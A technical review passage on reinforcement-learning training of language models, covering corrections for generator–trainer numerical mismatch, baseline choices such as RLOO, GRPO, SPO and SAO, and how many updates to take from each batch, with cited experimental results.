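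Marek and Ryabinin's score centering corrects for the mismatch without an importance ratio. The gradient of a token's log-probability averages zero when the training policy samples the token, but not when a slightly different generator does. This nonzero average pushes the weights in a direction unrelated to the reward, so score centering subtracts it. It matched or outperformed importance-sampling methods on Countdown and on mathematics with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

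### Long runs and the learning rate

The mismatch can grow during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with one update per batch. Around step 300, the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. They tried several forms of importance sampling. Most delayed the collapse but made it more complete, and only token-level TIS prevented it.

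Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ also kept the mismatch small, although the software and its precision were the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore argue that the mismatch depends on the weights that training produces, perhaps because rounding errors have larger effects for some weights than for others. This is compatible with the VeXact result if mismatch and poor updates make each other worse, since either removing the mismatch or making the updates smaller could then prevent this.

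A smaller learning rate helps because the expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square. Halving the rate halves the progress but reduces the damage to a quarter. Using a low rate from the start would slow progress early in a run, when training is stable, so Zhang, Li and colleagues start at the normal rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value.

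They base the interval on when responses suddenly lengthen, from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000. They treat this jump as an early warning because longer responses accumulate more mismatch. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the jump came at about step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps did not. In an 8-billion-parameter run, the jump came at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best.

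From these results they recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps. Two models are too few to establish that number, and an RLHF run may have no such jump. The general approach has better support, because the schedule also stabilised a run where token-level masking had failed, and it improved accuracy when added to TIS.

### Improving the wrong policy

Even a perfect importance weight gives the gradient for the policy in the training software, but people use the model through a generation engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, therefore argue that a run should judge each update by the generator's performance. Writing J for expected reward and k for the update number, they split the change in that performance into three parts:

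$$\begin{aligned}J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)={}&\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big]\\&+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]+\big[J(\pi_k)-J(\mu_k)\big].\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the model scores 60% in the generator and 61% in the training software. An update raises the training score to 63%, but the generator scores only 59% with the new weights. The generator's one-point loss is the sum of three parts, which are −4 points from the difference between the generator and the training software after the update, +2 from the improvement in the training software, and +1 from the difference between the training software and the generator before the update. Importance sampling addresses the last two parts but cannot ensure that the generator improves when the training policy does.

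MIPU (monotonic inference policy update) first updates the weights with TIS and copies them to the generator. It then generates responses to a set of validation prompts and checks whether the training software gives the better responses relatively more probability than the generator does. If that pattern is too strong, MIPU restores the previous weights.

Liang and colleagues tested it with 8-bit generation, which makes the mismatch larger. With it, Qwen3-4B averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for GRPO, 65.4% for TIS alone and 65.7% for a decaying learning rate. The validation test does more than slow training down, because rejecting updates at random did not prevent collapse, even though it rejected 67.0% of them, compared with 53.5% for the test.

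The drawback is lower sample utilisation. Every update needs extra validation responses, and each rejection discards the learning from a batch that has already been generated. The test also relies on an approximation, so it doesn't guarantee that an accepted update improves the generator.

### Removing the mismatch at its source

Qi and colleagues recommend switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 represents numbers near 1 eight times more finely, and switching to it made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. On their set of 1,460 problems, an ordinary importance-weighted policy gradient then reached 99% accuracy, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Using 32-bit precision for generation alone also stabilised BF16 training, but made generation take nearly three times as long.

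The drawback of FP16 is its narrower range. Its largest value is about 65,000, and very small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this rounding, training software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Qi and colleagues warn that values in very large models may still exceed the range.

FP16 helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a long run will stay stable. When Zhang, Li and colleagues used it in their longer experiment, the run collapsed much as it had with BF16, and their learning-rate schedule stabilised it. They started from a base model, while Qi and colleagues' test on 1,460 problems started from a model that had already learned to reason. That may not explain the different results, because Qi and colleagues also trained two larger base models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and FP16 did better than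 BF16 with both.

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues propose *Rollout Routing Replay* (R3). The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the training software uses the same ones. The training software still computes how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 reduced the KL divergence between the generation and training software from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for a dense model. It increased the time per token by 3.45%.

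The Routing Replay that Zheng and colleagues used with GRPO records which experts are chosen when the training software recomputes the old probabilities. This prevents routing changes between updates but not routing differences between the generator and the training software. It has no effect in runs with one update per batch, where R3 still works. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for such runs, measured by the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks within 180 steps. One run started from the base model and the other from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

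| Method | Fine-tuned model | Collapse | Base model | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | Step 105 | 69.2 | None |
| GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | None | 70.7 | None |
| GRPO with TIS and R3 | 70.1 | None | 69.2 | None |

R3 had the best score for both models, and adding TIS to it did not help. On a software engineering task with automatic tests, GRPO scored 31.8% and collapsed after about 90 steps, while GRPO with R3 scored 38.6% and stayed stable.

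Li, Xu and colleagues instead remove the tokens most vulnerable to mismatch. At each position, the generation and training software both exclude any token whose probability is less than about two millionths of the most likely token's, then rescale the remaining probabilities. This slightly changes the policy that the run optimises. In a test with Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, combining this rule with masking gave a peak AIME 2025 score 26.55% higher than the uncorrected run's.

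An engine like VeXact removes the mismatch completely, but it fixes the order of every sum, which prevents some of the optimisations that make generation fast. If the engine is too slow for a full run, a shorter run with it can serve as a reference for choosing the correction and its limits.

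## One response or several per prompt

Importance weights and clipping determine how much an old response counts, but each response's gradient also depends on its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. A poor baseline makes the gradient noisy even when every response is fresh. The way a run divides its responses among prompts largely determines how good the baseline can be. A run with a budget of 2,048 responses can draw one for each of 2,048 prompts or eight for each of 256. Drawing eight per prompt covers fewer prompts but shows how well the model usually does on each one.

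### Where the baseline comes from

PPO's critic can give every token its own baseline, but it is usually as large as the policy. GRPO's group mean saves the memory and computation that a critic needs, as *SAPO* (2026) explains in a study of training with one response per prompt. Other methods get their baselines in different ways:

| Method | Baseline | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A critic's prediction | A second network |
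| REINFORCE with a moving average | The average reward so far, over all prompts | Almost none |
| ReMax | The reward of a response built from the most likely token at each step | One extra response per prompt |
| RLOO | The average reward of the other responses to the prompt | At least two responses per prompt |
| GRPO | The average reward of the whole group | At least two responses per prompt |
| SPO | A running estimate of the prompt's average reward | Several responses per prompt before training |

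Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 8, 7, 5 and 4. For the best response, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average of the other three rewards, 5.33, as the baseline, which gives an advantage of 2.67. GRPO uses the average of all four, 6, which gives an advantage of 2 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With four responses, GRPO's advantage before this division is always three-quarters of RLOO's, so without the division the two methods push the policy in the same direction.

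ReMax doesn't train on its extra response. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO because it trains on every response and uses each one in the baselines for the others.

### How much noise a baseline adds

Let σ² be the variance of the rewards for one prompt. If the baseline equals the prompt's expected reward, the advantage also has a variance of σ². A baseline that is off by e raises the average squared advantage to σ² + e², and the noise in the gradient grows roughly in proportion. RLOO's baseline is an average of k − 1 rewards, where k is the number of responses to the prompt, so

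$$\operatorname{Var}(A_i)=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k-1}\right).$$

This is 2σ² with two responses, 1.33σ² with four and 1.14σ² with eight, so most of the benefit of a larger group comes from the first few responses.

A moving average over all prompts can be a much worse baseline than RLOO's. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the moving average gives advantages with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. With RLOO, the variance is 2 with two responses per prompt and 1.33 with four.

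ReMax's baseline works best when the most likely response earns a typical reward. If the model answers a problem correctly 90% of the time, the average squared advantage is 11% above the variance of the rewards when the most likely response is correct, and ten times the variance when it is wrong.

The expected reward is not always the best baseline, because responses also differ in how strongly they affect the weights. In the earlier example with response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, using the expected reward of 0.8 as the baseline gave a gradient variance of 2.25, while a baseline of 0.2 would have given zero. The expected reward is still the usual target because it is much easier to estimate.

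Groups have a second cost, which is that they cover fewer prompts. Let W be the variance of one response's gradient around its prompt's true gradient, given a perfect baseline, and let B be the variance of the true gradients between prompts. For N responses in total, the variance of the batch gradient is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k}{k-1}W+kB\right)\ \text{with groups of } k,\qquad \frac{1}{N}\big((1+\epsilon)W+B\big)\ \text{with single responses},$$

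where ε is the extra noise from errors in the single-response baseline. If B is 1% of W, groups of eight have a variance of 1.22W/N. Single responses do better as long as ε is below about 0.21. In the reward-model example, a moving average has an ε of 4, so groups would do far better. The choice between one response and several therefore depends on whether the run can get a good baseline for each prompt without a group.

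### Groups that carry no signal

When rewards are simply right or wrong, every response in a group may earn the same reward. All the advantages are then zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G responses is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If each response is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all eight responses in a group are correct or all are wrong is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.05. Doubling the group to sixteen reduces the last two figures to 19% and 44%. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example of a hard question and an easier one. All eight responses to the hard question fail, so they provide no learning signal. The second response to the easier question is correct, so eight are more than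 it needs.

When Xu and Ding (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the share of responses in groups without a signal rose from about 60% to over 80%.

One remedy is to keep generating until a prompt has produced both a right and a wrong answer, which is how Xu and Ding describe DAPO's dynamic sampling. They calculate that the expected number of responses is

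$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1,$$

or 3 when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.1 and about 100 when p is 0.01. They also warn that published learning curves for dynamic sampling usually count only learning steps. The number of sampling steps can be about five times larger.

Xu and Ding estimate that at a 90% success rate, GRPO with groups of eight has about 1.97 times the gradient variance of their single-response method. They multiply the noise from the group's baseline by a second factor for groups without a signal. This counts the same loss twice, because RLOO's variance formula already averages over all groups, and the larger advantages in mixed groups make up for the groups with none. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the variance is only about 14% higher than with a perfect baseline, or about 17% higher when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

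The larger waste is sampling eight responses to a prompt from which the model has little left to learn. Even with a perfect baseline, a response's squared signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on the prompt, so it is 2.8 times as high at a 50% success rate as at 90%. Choosing better prompts can reduce this waste, whether or not responses are sampled in groups.

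Reward model scores are continuous, so two different responses almost never tie and nearly every group provides some signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify meaningless differences. If two responses score 4.00 and 4.02, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 9. RLOO gives them −0.02 and +0.02, so a difference that may be only reward-model error has little effect on the policy.

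### REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO in RLHF

Ahmadian and colleagues also compared these baselines in their RLHF experiments. GPT-4 judged the final models' responses against the datasets' reference summaries or preferred replies. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons each method won. The policy-gradient method in the table uses a critic's prediction as its baseline but has no importance ratio or clipping.

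| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Conversations, Pythia-6.9B | Conversations, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, and so did REINFORCE with one response per prompt and a single average reward as its baseline. With four responses per prompt, RLOO generated about four times as many responses as REINFORCE, so these results don't show that several responses per prompt are better when the total number of responses is fixed. Averaged over the three columns, moving from one response to two raised the win rate from 54.6% to 61.3%. Moving from two to four added only 0.6 points, and on Pythia conversations it lowered the win rate.

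The policy gradient with a critic came close to REINFORCE in the first two columns, so the results also don't show that critics make poor baselines. PPO probably did worse because of how it used the critic. PPO usually computes advantages with *generalised advantage estimation*, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the critic only supplies a baseline for the final reward, so its errors add noise but no bias. With a lower λ, the advantage relies more on the critic's predictions for later parts of the response, and errors in those predictions can bias the gradient.

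Ahmadian and colleagues tested λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 with Llama on conversations. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased. They conclude that RLHF gradients have so little variance that reducing it further isn't worth the added bias.

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO on Llama conversations should be treated with some caution. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and PPO's replies were only about a quarter as long as those from RLOO with four responses per prompt. The PPO run may have settled on answers that were too short. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones.

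RAFT generates several responses per prompt and trains only on the best. RLOO with two responses matched or beat RAFT with four on Pythia's test reward, so it learned more from each response. Adding large random errors to the rewards also hurt RAFT more than RLOO, since an error can change which response ranks first and RAFT discards the rest.

### A running estimate for each prompt

SPO (single-stream policy optimisation), from Xu and Ding, draws one response per prompt and remembers how well the policy did on that prompt before. For rewards of 0 or 1, it stores two numbers per prompt, a weighted count of successes α and a weighted count of failures β. The baseline is α/(α + β). After a response with reward r, SPO updates the counts:

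$$\alpha\leftarrow\rho\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\rho\beta+(1-r).$$

The factor ρ reduces the weight of old results. It equals 2^(−D/D_half), where D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that last answered the prompt, and D_half sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, so the estimate draws on the equivalent of about 8 to 25 responses.

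Suppose the policy solved a prompt in six of eight attempts before training. SPO starts with α = 6 and β = 2, which gives a baseline of 0.75. If the next response is wrong, its advantage is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. With ρ = 0.875, the counts then become 5.25 and 2.75, and the baseline for the next visit falls to 0.66. SPO computes the advantage before it updates the counts, so the baseline doesn't depend on the current response and doesn't bias the gradient.

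If the success rate stays constant, this estimate is less noisy than one computed from a group of responses. With ρ at 0.875, it adds about 7% to the variance, compared with 14% for RLOO with eight responses. But the policy keeps changing between visits to a prompt. If the success rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 and the estimate is still 0.5, the error adds 19% to the variance.

SPO then normalises the advantages over the whole batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO normalises each group separately, so a lone failure on an easy prompt and a lone success on a hard one get equal and opposite advantages, regardless of the model's past results. SPO compares each result with the expected result for that prompt, and a standard deviation from 2,048 advantages is much more stable than one from eight rewards.

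The stored estimates also help to choose prompts. SPO samples a prompt with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05,$$

where v̂ is the estimated success rate. The model therefore sees a prompt that it solves half the time 11 times as often as one that it always or never solves. SPO makes this choice before generating anything, whereas dynamic sampling discovers that a prompt is uninformative only after paying for the responses.

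### SPO's results and start-up cost

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding correct answers. GRPO used 256 prompts with eight responses each, and SPO used 2,048 prompts with one each. Both made eight updates per batch. They evaluated the models on five competition benchmarks, sampling 32 responses to each problem.

| Measure | Starting model | GRPO | SPO |
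|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 57.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Average accuracy of one response | 48.1 | 55.7 | 56.0 |

The 3.4-point gain applies only to the majority vote. Individual responses were 0.3 points more accurate, and SPO was 2.7 points behind on AIME 2024. SPO may have made correct answers more consistent without making them much more frequent overall.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from drawing single responses. The ablations, which used smaller batches and one benchmark, tested the baseline and its starting values but not the choice of prompts. Removing the baseline greatly reduced accuracy. Starting the baseline estimates without any responses made training unstable at first and lowered the final accuracy. SPO also beat A*-PO, which calculates a fixed baseline for each prompt before training. A fixed baseline becomes less accurate as the policy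 learns to use tools.

The starting values require eight responses per prompt. For 10,000 prompts, that is 80,000 responses, the same number as in 39 training batches. Xu and Ding suggest sharing the starting values among runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts. In a single RLHF run like InstructGPT's, which used each prompt only about eight times, generating eight more responses per prompt at the start would nearly double the total.

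For tasks with tools, Xu and Ding also report, from a simulation rather than a training run, that SPO can collect a batch 4.35 times as fast as a group method. Both methods started 48 responses and needed 24. The group method took the first three complete groups of eight, which required 486 seconds because each group had to wait for its slowest response. SPO took the first 24 responses to finish, in 112 seconds. Always discarding the slower half would bias the batch towards problems that the policy can answer quickly. Keeping those responses for a later batch would avoid that bias, but they would then come from an older version of the policy.

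### A critic for single responses

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, which uses a critic instead of stored estimates. SAO is designed for agents that take many steps with tools, in systems that generate responses and train at the same time. Each response can go into training as soon as it finishes, whereas a group method would have to wait for all eight responses while the policy kept changing.

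The method depends on an accurate critic, so Hou and colleagues first train the critic on a large set of responses with known rewards. During reinforcement learning, they update the critic twice for every policy update so it can keep up with the policy. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, where training was least stable, and update its mixture-of-experts layers.

Tool outputs need special treatment because the policy doesn't write them. When the policy calls a program, SAO links the last token before the program's output directly to the first token the policy writes afterwards, so the critic doesn't have to predict rewards in the middle of that output. After 400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 89.8% with one advantage per token and 87.3% or less with one advantage per step of the agent's work.

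Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a Python interpreter and, separately, on programming tasks. The rewards came from correct answers and passing tests. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps on mathematics, so the fairer comparison is with GRPO using SAO's rule for masking tokens with extreme ratios:

| Benchmark | GRPO with the same masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
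| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

On mathematics, both methods used 128 responses per batch. GRPO used eight responses per prompt, so each of its batches contained only 16 prompts, and its gradient therefore depended heavily on which prompts were in the batch.

The table of results also lists SAO with only the masking rule, apparently without the changes to how the critic trains. It scored 94.2 on AIME 2025 and 71.5 on BeyondAIME, less than a point above GRPO on each. If that reading is right, most of SAO's lead comes from the better critic and little from single responses alone. The ablations point the same way:

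| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Critic with all layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |

Z.AI, where Hou and Li did this work as interns, also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. This shows that the method can run at a large scale, but Hou and colleagues do not compare it with GRPO at that size. They also caution that their conclusions may not transfer to RLHF without tools.

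### Why a running average worked in one study and failed in the other

The version of SAO that used a running average of each prompt's past rewards ended training with almost the same performance it started with. SPO also relies on a prompt's past rewards, yet it matched or beat GRPO. Hou and colleagues state that SPO does worse than SAO, but they tested this simpler average in place of SPO, and it lacks several of SPO's features.

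The most important difference may be the starting responses, which give SPO an estimate for every prompt before training begins. Hou and colleagues describe no such step for their running average. A run with 10,000 prompts and 128 prompts per batch would return to each prompt about once every 78 steps. Its averages would contain very few rewards for a long time, and those rewards would come from much older policies. SPO's larger batches return to each prompt in fewer steps and average out more of the noise from a poor baseline.

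SPO also discounts older results faster when the policy has changed more, normalises over a large batch and favours prompts of medium difficulty. No published experiment separates these explanations. SAO's ablation is good evidence against a simple running average in a run with small batches, but weak evidence against SPO.

A critic has a clearer advantage when prompts don't repeat or when the reward changes. Hou and colleagues simulated a changing reward with a writing task closer to RLHF. Another language model judged each response for quality and style, and the preferred style changed twice during training. Their comparison method used the average of the last 128 rewards across all prompts. After each change, this average still reflected the old preference, and the policy took longer to recover than with SAO's critic. In a real product, each user request may produce only one response and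 one piece of feedback, which rules out group baselines.

### The cost of starting a critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAO without one in *Li²SAO*. Their version, LiSAO, starts the critic as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains it for ten steps before the first policy update. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, using 128 responses per step for every method. In one set of runs the model wrote ordinary solutions, and in the other it used Python. The table gives each method's difference from GRPO in average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, in percentage points.

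| Training step | LiSAO, ordinary solutions | LiSAO, Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.9 | −6.0 |
| 500 | −1.7 | +1.4 |

Bai and colleagues trace the early deficit to the critic's low *explained variance*. This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always predicts the average return. At step 10, when the policy began to learn, it was about −3 for ordinary solutions and −5 for Python, so the critic was much worse than always predicting the average. It reached zero after about 30 steps for ordinary solutions and 36 for Python.

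That can't explain all of the deficit. On ordinary solutions, LiSAO's training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when the critic was already better than a constant. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic helps less when a single piece of reasoning is rewarded only at the end, because a group of responses already provides a good baseline. With tools, a critic can help separate a good plan from a later mistake.

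Li²SAO samples a group of responses per prompt until the critic is ready. It begins with 16 prompts and eight responses to each, and trains the policy with GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward will be above or below its group's average. If the critic predicted the reward itself, it could reduce its error just by recognising easy prompts, without learning to tell good responses from bad ones. An additional loss trains the critic to rank correct responses above incorrect ones.

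Each run switches to 128 prompts with one response each once the critic meets two conditions for ten steps in a row. Its explained variance within groups must exceed 0.2, and it must rank more than 65% of pairs correctly, with both figures smoothed over recent steps. Each run switches by step 150 even if the critic hasn't met these conditions. The two runs switched at steps 142 and 137.

| Method | Ordinary solutions, final accuracy | Python, final accuracy |
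|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 67.0 | 64.6 |

Li²SAO also led both methods at step 100. The three AIME papers contain only 90 problems, so differences of one or two points are uncertain. But Li²SAO removed the early deficit on ordinary solutions, a large effect that put it 17.3 points ahead of LiSAO there at step 100.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the differences were smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, trained with rewards from automatic tests, solved 24.6% of the tasks with GRPO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 27.2% with Li²SAO. For a version of the model already specialised for code, the figures were 52.8%, 53.2% and 54.2%. LiSAO's lead over GRPO was four tasks with the first model and two with the second.

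The measured time savings were also much smaller than SPO's simulated ones. On eight GPUs, 500 steps of ordinary mathematics took GRPO 51.5 hours with four GPUs generating responses and 36.4 hours with six. LiSAO took 31.8 hours and Li²SAO 28.9, although both also had to train a critic. LiSAO, which uses single responses throughout, was about 1.14 times as fast as GRPO's faster arrangement. With Python, it was about 1.12 times as fast. The gain would probably be smaller still in an RLHF run whose responses are short and similar in length, because little time would be spent waiting for the slowest response in each group.

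## How many updates to take from each batch

Once a batch of responses has rewards and advantages, the next choice is how many optimiser steps to take on it before discarding it. Taking more steps reduces the amount of generation needed per step, but increases the lag between the policy being trained and the one that generated the responses.

### Batch size, minibatch size and inner epochs

If a batch contains B responses, each minibatch contains M of them, and the run makes E passes over the batch, the number of updates per batch is

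$$U=\frac{E\,B}{M}.$$

Each response contributes to E of these updates, and the last update has a lag of U − 1.

To get four updates from 512 responses, one can either split them into four minibatches of 128 and make a single pass, or train on all 512 four times. The lag rises from zero to three either way. Splitting processes each response once, so it takes little more computation than a single update on all 512, but each gradient averages a quarter as many responses and has about four times the variance. Four full passes use all 512 responses in every gradient, but they take four times as much training computation, and all four gradients contain the same sampling noise.

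Settings can differ a lot between RLHF projects. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts. The table compares its settings with InstructGPT's.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Summarisation replication |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Responses per minibatch | 64 | 512 |
| Inner epochs | 1 | 4 |
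| Updates per batch | 8 | 4 |
| Average lag, in updates | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Responses generated in the run | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Updates in the run | 4,000 | about 7,800 |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.02 | 0.05 |

InstructGPT's training used each response only once, but it made twice as many updates per generated response and had more than twice the average lag. The number of inner epochs is therefore a poor guide to how off-policy a run is unless the minibatch size is also known.

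Neither column gives tuned, optimal values to copy. Huang and colleagues closely followed the original summarisation study except in the learning rate, so they largely inherited their four inner epochs from it.

They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same text a different probability on every pass. PPO's ratios would then differ from 1 even before the first update, and the clipping would respond to random noise as well as to changes in the policy.

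### How much time extra passes save

Suppose a run makes one full-batch update per batch, spending 85% of its time on generation and 15% on the update. Each further pass over the batch adds another 15%, so four passes take 0.85 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.45 times as long as one. They give four updates, so the time per update falls to 1.45/4, or 36% of what it was, which is a 2.8-fold speedup. Since every pass takes 0.15, reuse cannot speed up the updates more than 1/0.15, or 6.7-fold.

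The gain depends heavily on the share of time that generation takes:

| Share of time spent on generation | Two passes | Four passes | Sixteen passes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2× |
| 70% | 1.5× | 2.1× | 2.9× | 3.3× |
| 85% | 1.7× | 2.8× | 4.9× | 6.7× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 3.5× | 9.1× | 20× |

This calculation groups reward model scoring with generation, because each response needs only one score no matter how many times the run trains on it. The reference policy's log-probabilities also need to be computed only once per response, so they belong in the same group.

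The 85% figure is an assumption, but some real runs come close to it. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) timed runs of *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The differences between runs with one update per batch and runs with four imply that generation and the teacher's scoring took about 83% of the time in the one-update runs for one pair of models and 91% for another. Taking four updates per batch cut the time per update by factors of about 2.7 and 3.1, respectively.

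### When another update is worth making

Taking four updates per batch gives 2.8 times as many updates per hour when generation takes 85% of the time at one update per batch. Learning speeds up by the same factor only if every update improves the policy as much as the first. If each update brings half the improvement of the one before, progress per hour is 1.30 times the single-update rate with two updates per batch, 1.35 times with three and 1.29 times with four. Under this assumption, three updates per batch is best, and most of the apparent 2.8-fold gain disappears.

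Even so, a second update doesn't have to help much to be worthwhile. It adds 15% to the original time, so it speeds up learning if it brings more than 15% of the first update's improvement. If generation made up only half of the original time, the second update would have to bring more than 50%. This calculation ignores the risk that an update on old responses can make the policy worse.

Later updates on the same batch are likely to be less useful, because each pass repeats the same noise and reward errors, clipping removes more tokens from the gradient, and the stored advantages go out of date.

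The theory behind PPO also gives a reason to limit reuse. It provides a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward, and this bound weakens as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), a study of reinforcement learning outside language models, notes that each extra pass starts from a weaker guarantee, and that after enough passes there may be no guarantee left. It proposes stopping reuse before that point instead of fixing the number of passes in advance. The original bound is hard to use for this because it depends on the largest divergence between the two policies, which is intractable to estimate. For long responses, even a tiny change in the policy makes the worst-case bounds too loose to be useful, so the number of passes has to be chosen by experiment.

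### Replacing new responses with extra passes

The most direct experiment is to compare two runs with the same number of updates, where one generates fewer responses and makes more passes over them. If the final models are equally good, the extra passes have replaced new responses.

*Reusing Rollouts under Policy Lag* made this comparison for PNPO, the method that weights each token by the geometric mean of the ratios up to that point. The task was long mathematical reasoning with checkable answers. Both runs made 2,400 updates:

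| PNPO run | Batches generated | Updates per batch | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inner epoch | 600 | 4 | 49.56 |
| Four inner epochs | 150 | 16 | 49.66 |

The run with four epochs needed a quarter as many batches and performed no worse. If generation took 85% of the time with one epoch, total time would again fall by a factor of 2.8, though the comparison is in updates and batches rather than hours.

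The effect of extra epochs seems to have depended on the weighting method. With four epochs, PNPO's average of its best scores on three benchmarks was 50.24, 3.00 points above GSPO's. With one epoch, PNPO had no consistent lead, so the extra passes probably hurt GSPO more. Four epochs may therefore lower scores in a run that uses a different ratio.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tested sample reuse on a different kind of task. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to turn a written planning problem, such as scheduling staff or blending materials, into a program for an optimisation solver. The reward was 1 if the solver's result was correct and 0 otherwise. Each batch had 32 prompts with eight responses each, and both runs made 80 updates.

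| Measure | One update per batch | Four updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Batches generated | 80 | 20 |
| Responses generated | 20,480 | 5,120 |
| Tokens generated, in millions | 57.55 | 10.08 |
| Test problems solved, out of 93 | 21 | 24 |

The reuse run generated 82.5% fewer tokens than the other run. Reuse directly accounts for a 75% reduction, and the rest came from shorter responses, which averaged 1,968 tokens in the reuse run and 2,810 in the other.

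The accuracy comparison is weak evidence because it uses one random seed and one attempt per problem, and a gap of three problems is only 3.2 percentage points. On another set of problems, the same untrained weights scored from 33.9% to 40.1% in repeated tests because small numerical differences changed which experts processed a token. With a higher token limit, the untrained model averaged 26.9% on the 93 problems, higher than either trained model scored here. The two runs may have ended with similar accuracy partly because neither had learned much in 80 updates.

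### Updating the advantages between passes

The reuse run in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* repeated GRPO's updates and also addressed outdated advantages. Suppose the policy solved a prompt in 50% of its attempts when it generated the batch and now solves it 70% of the time. The advantage of a correct answer, before dividing by the standard deviation, should then fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

Before each extra update, the training software computes new log-probabilities for the stored responses. For response i, let z_i be the average change in log-probability per token since the batch was generated. The method gives each response in a group the weight

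$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/0.03)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/0.03)},$$

and estimates the current success rate as the weighted average of the rewards. Dividing by 0.03 is the same as multiplying by about 33, so the weights are those of self-normalised importance sampling for responses of about 33 tokens, whatever their real length. This keeps the variance down at the price of some bias.

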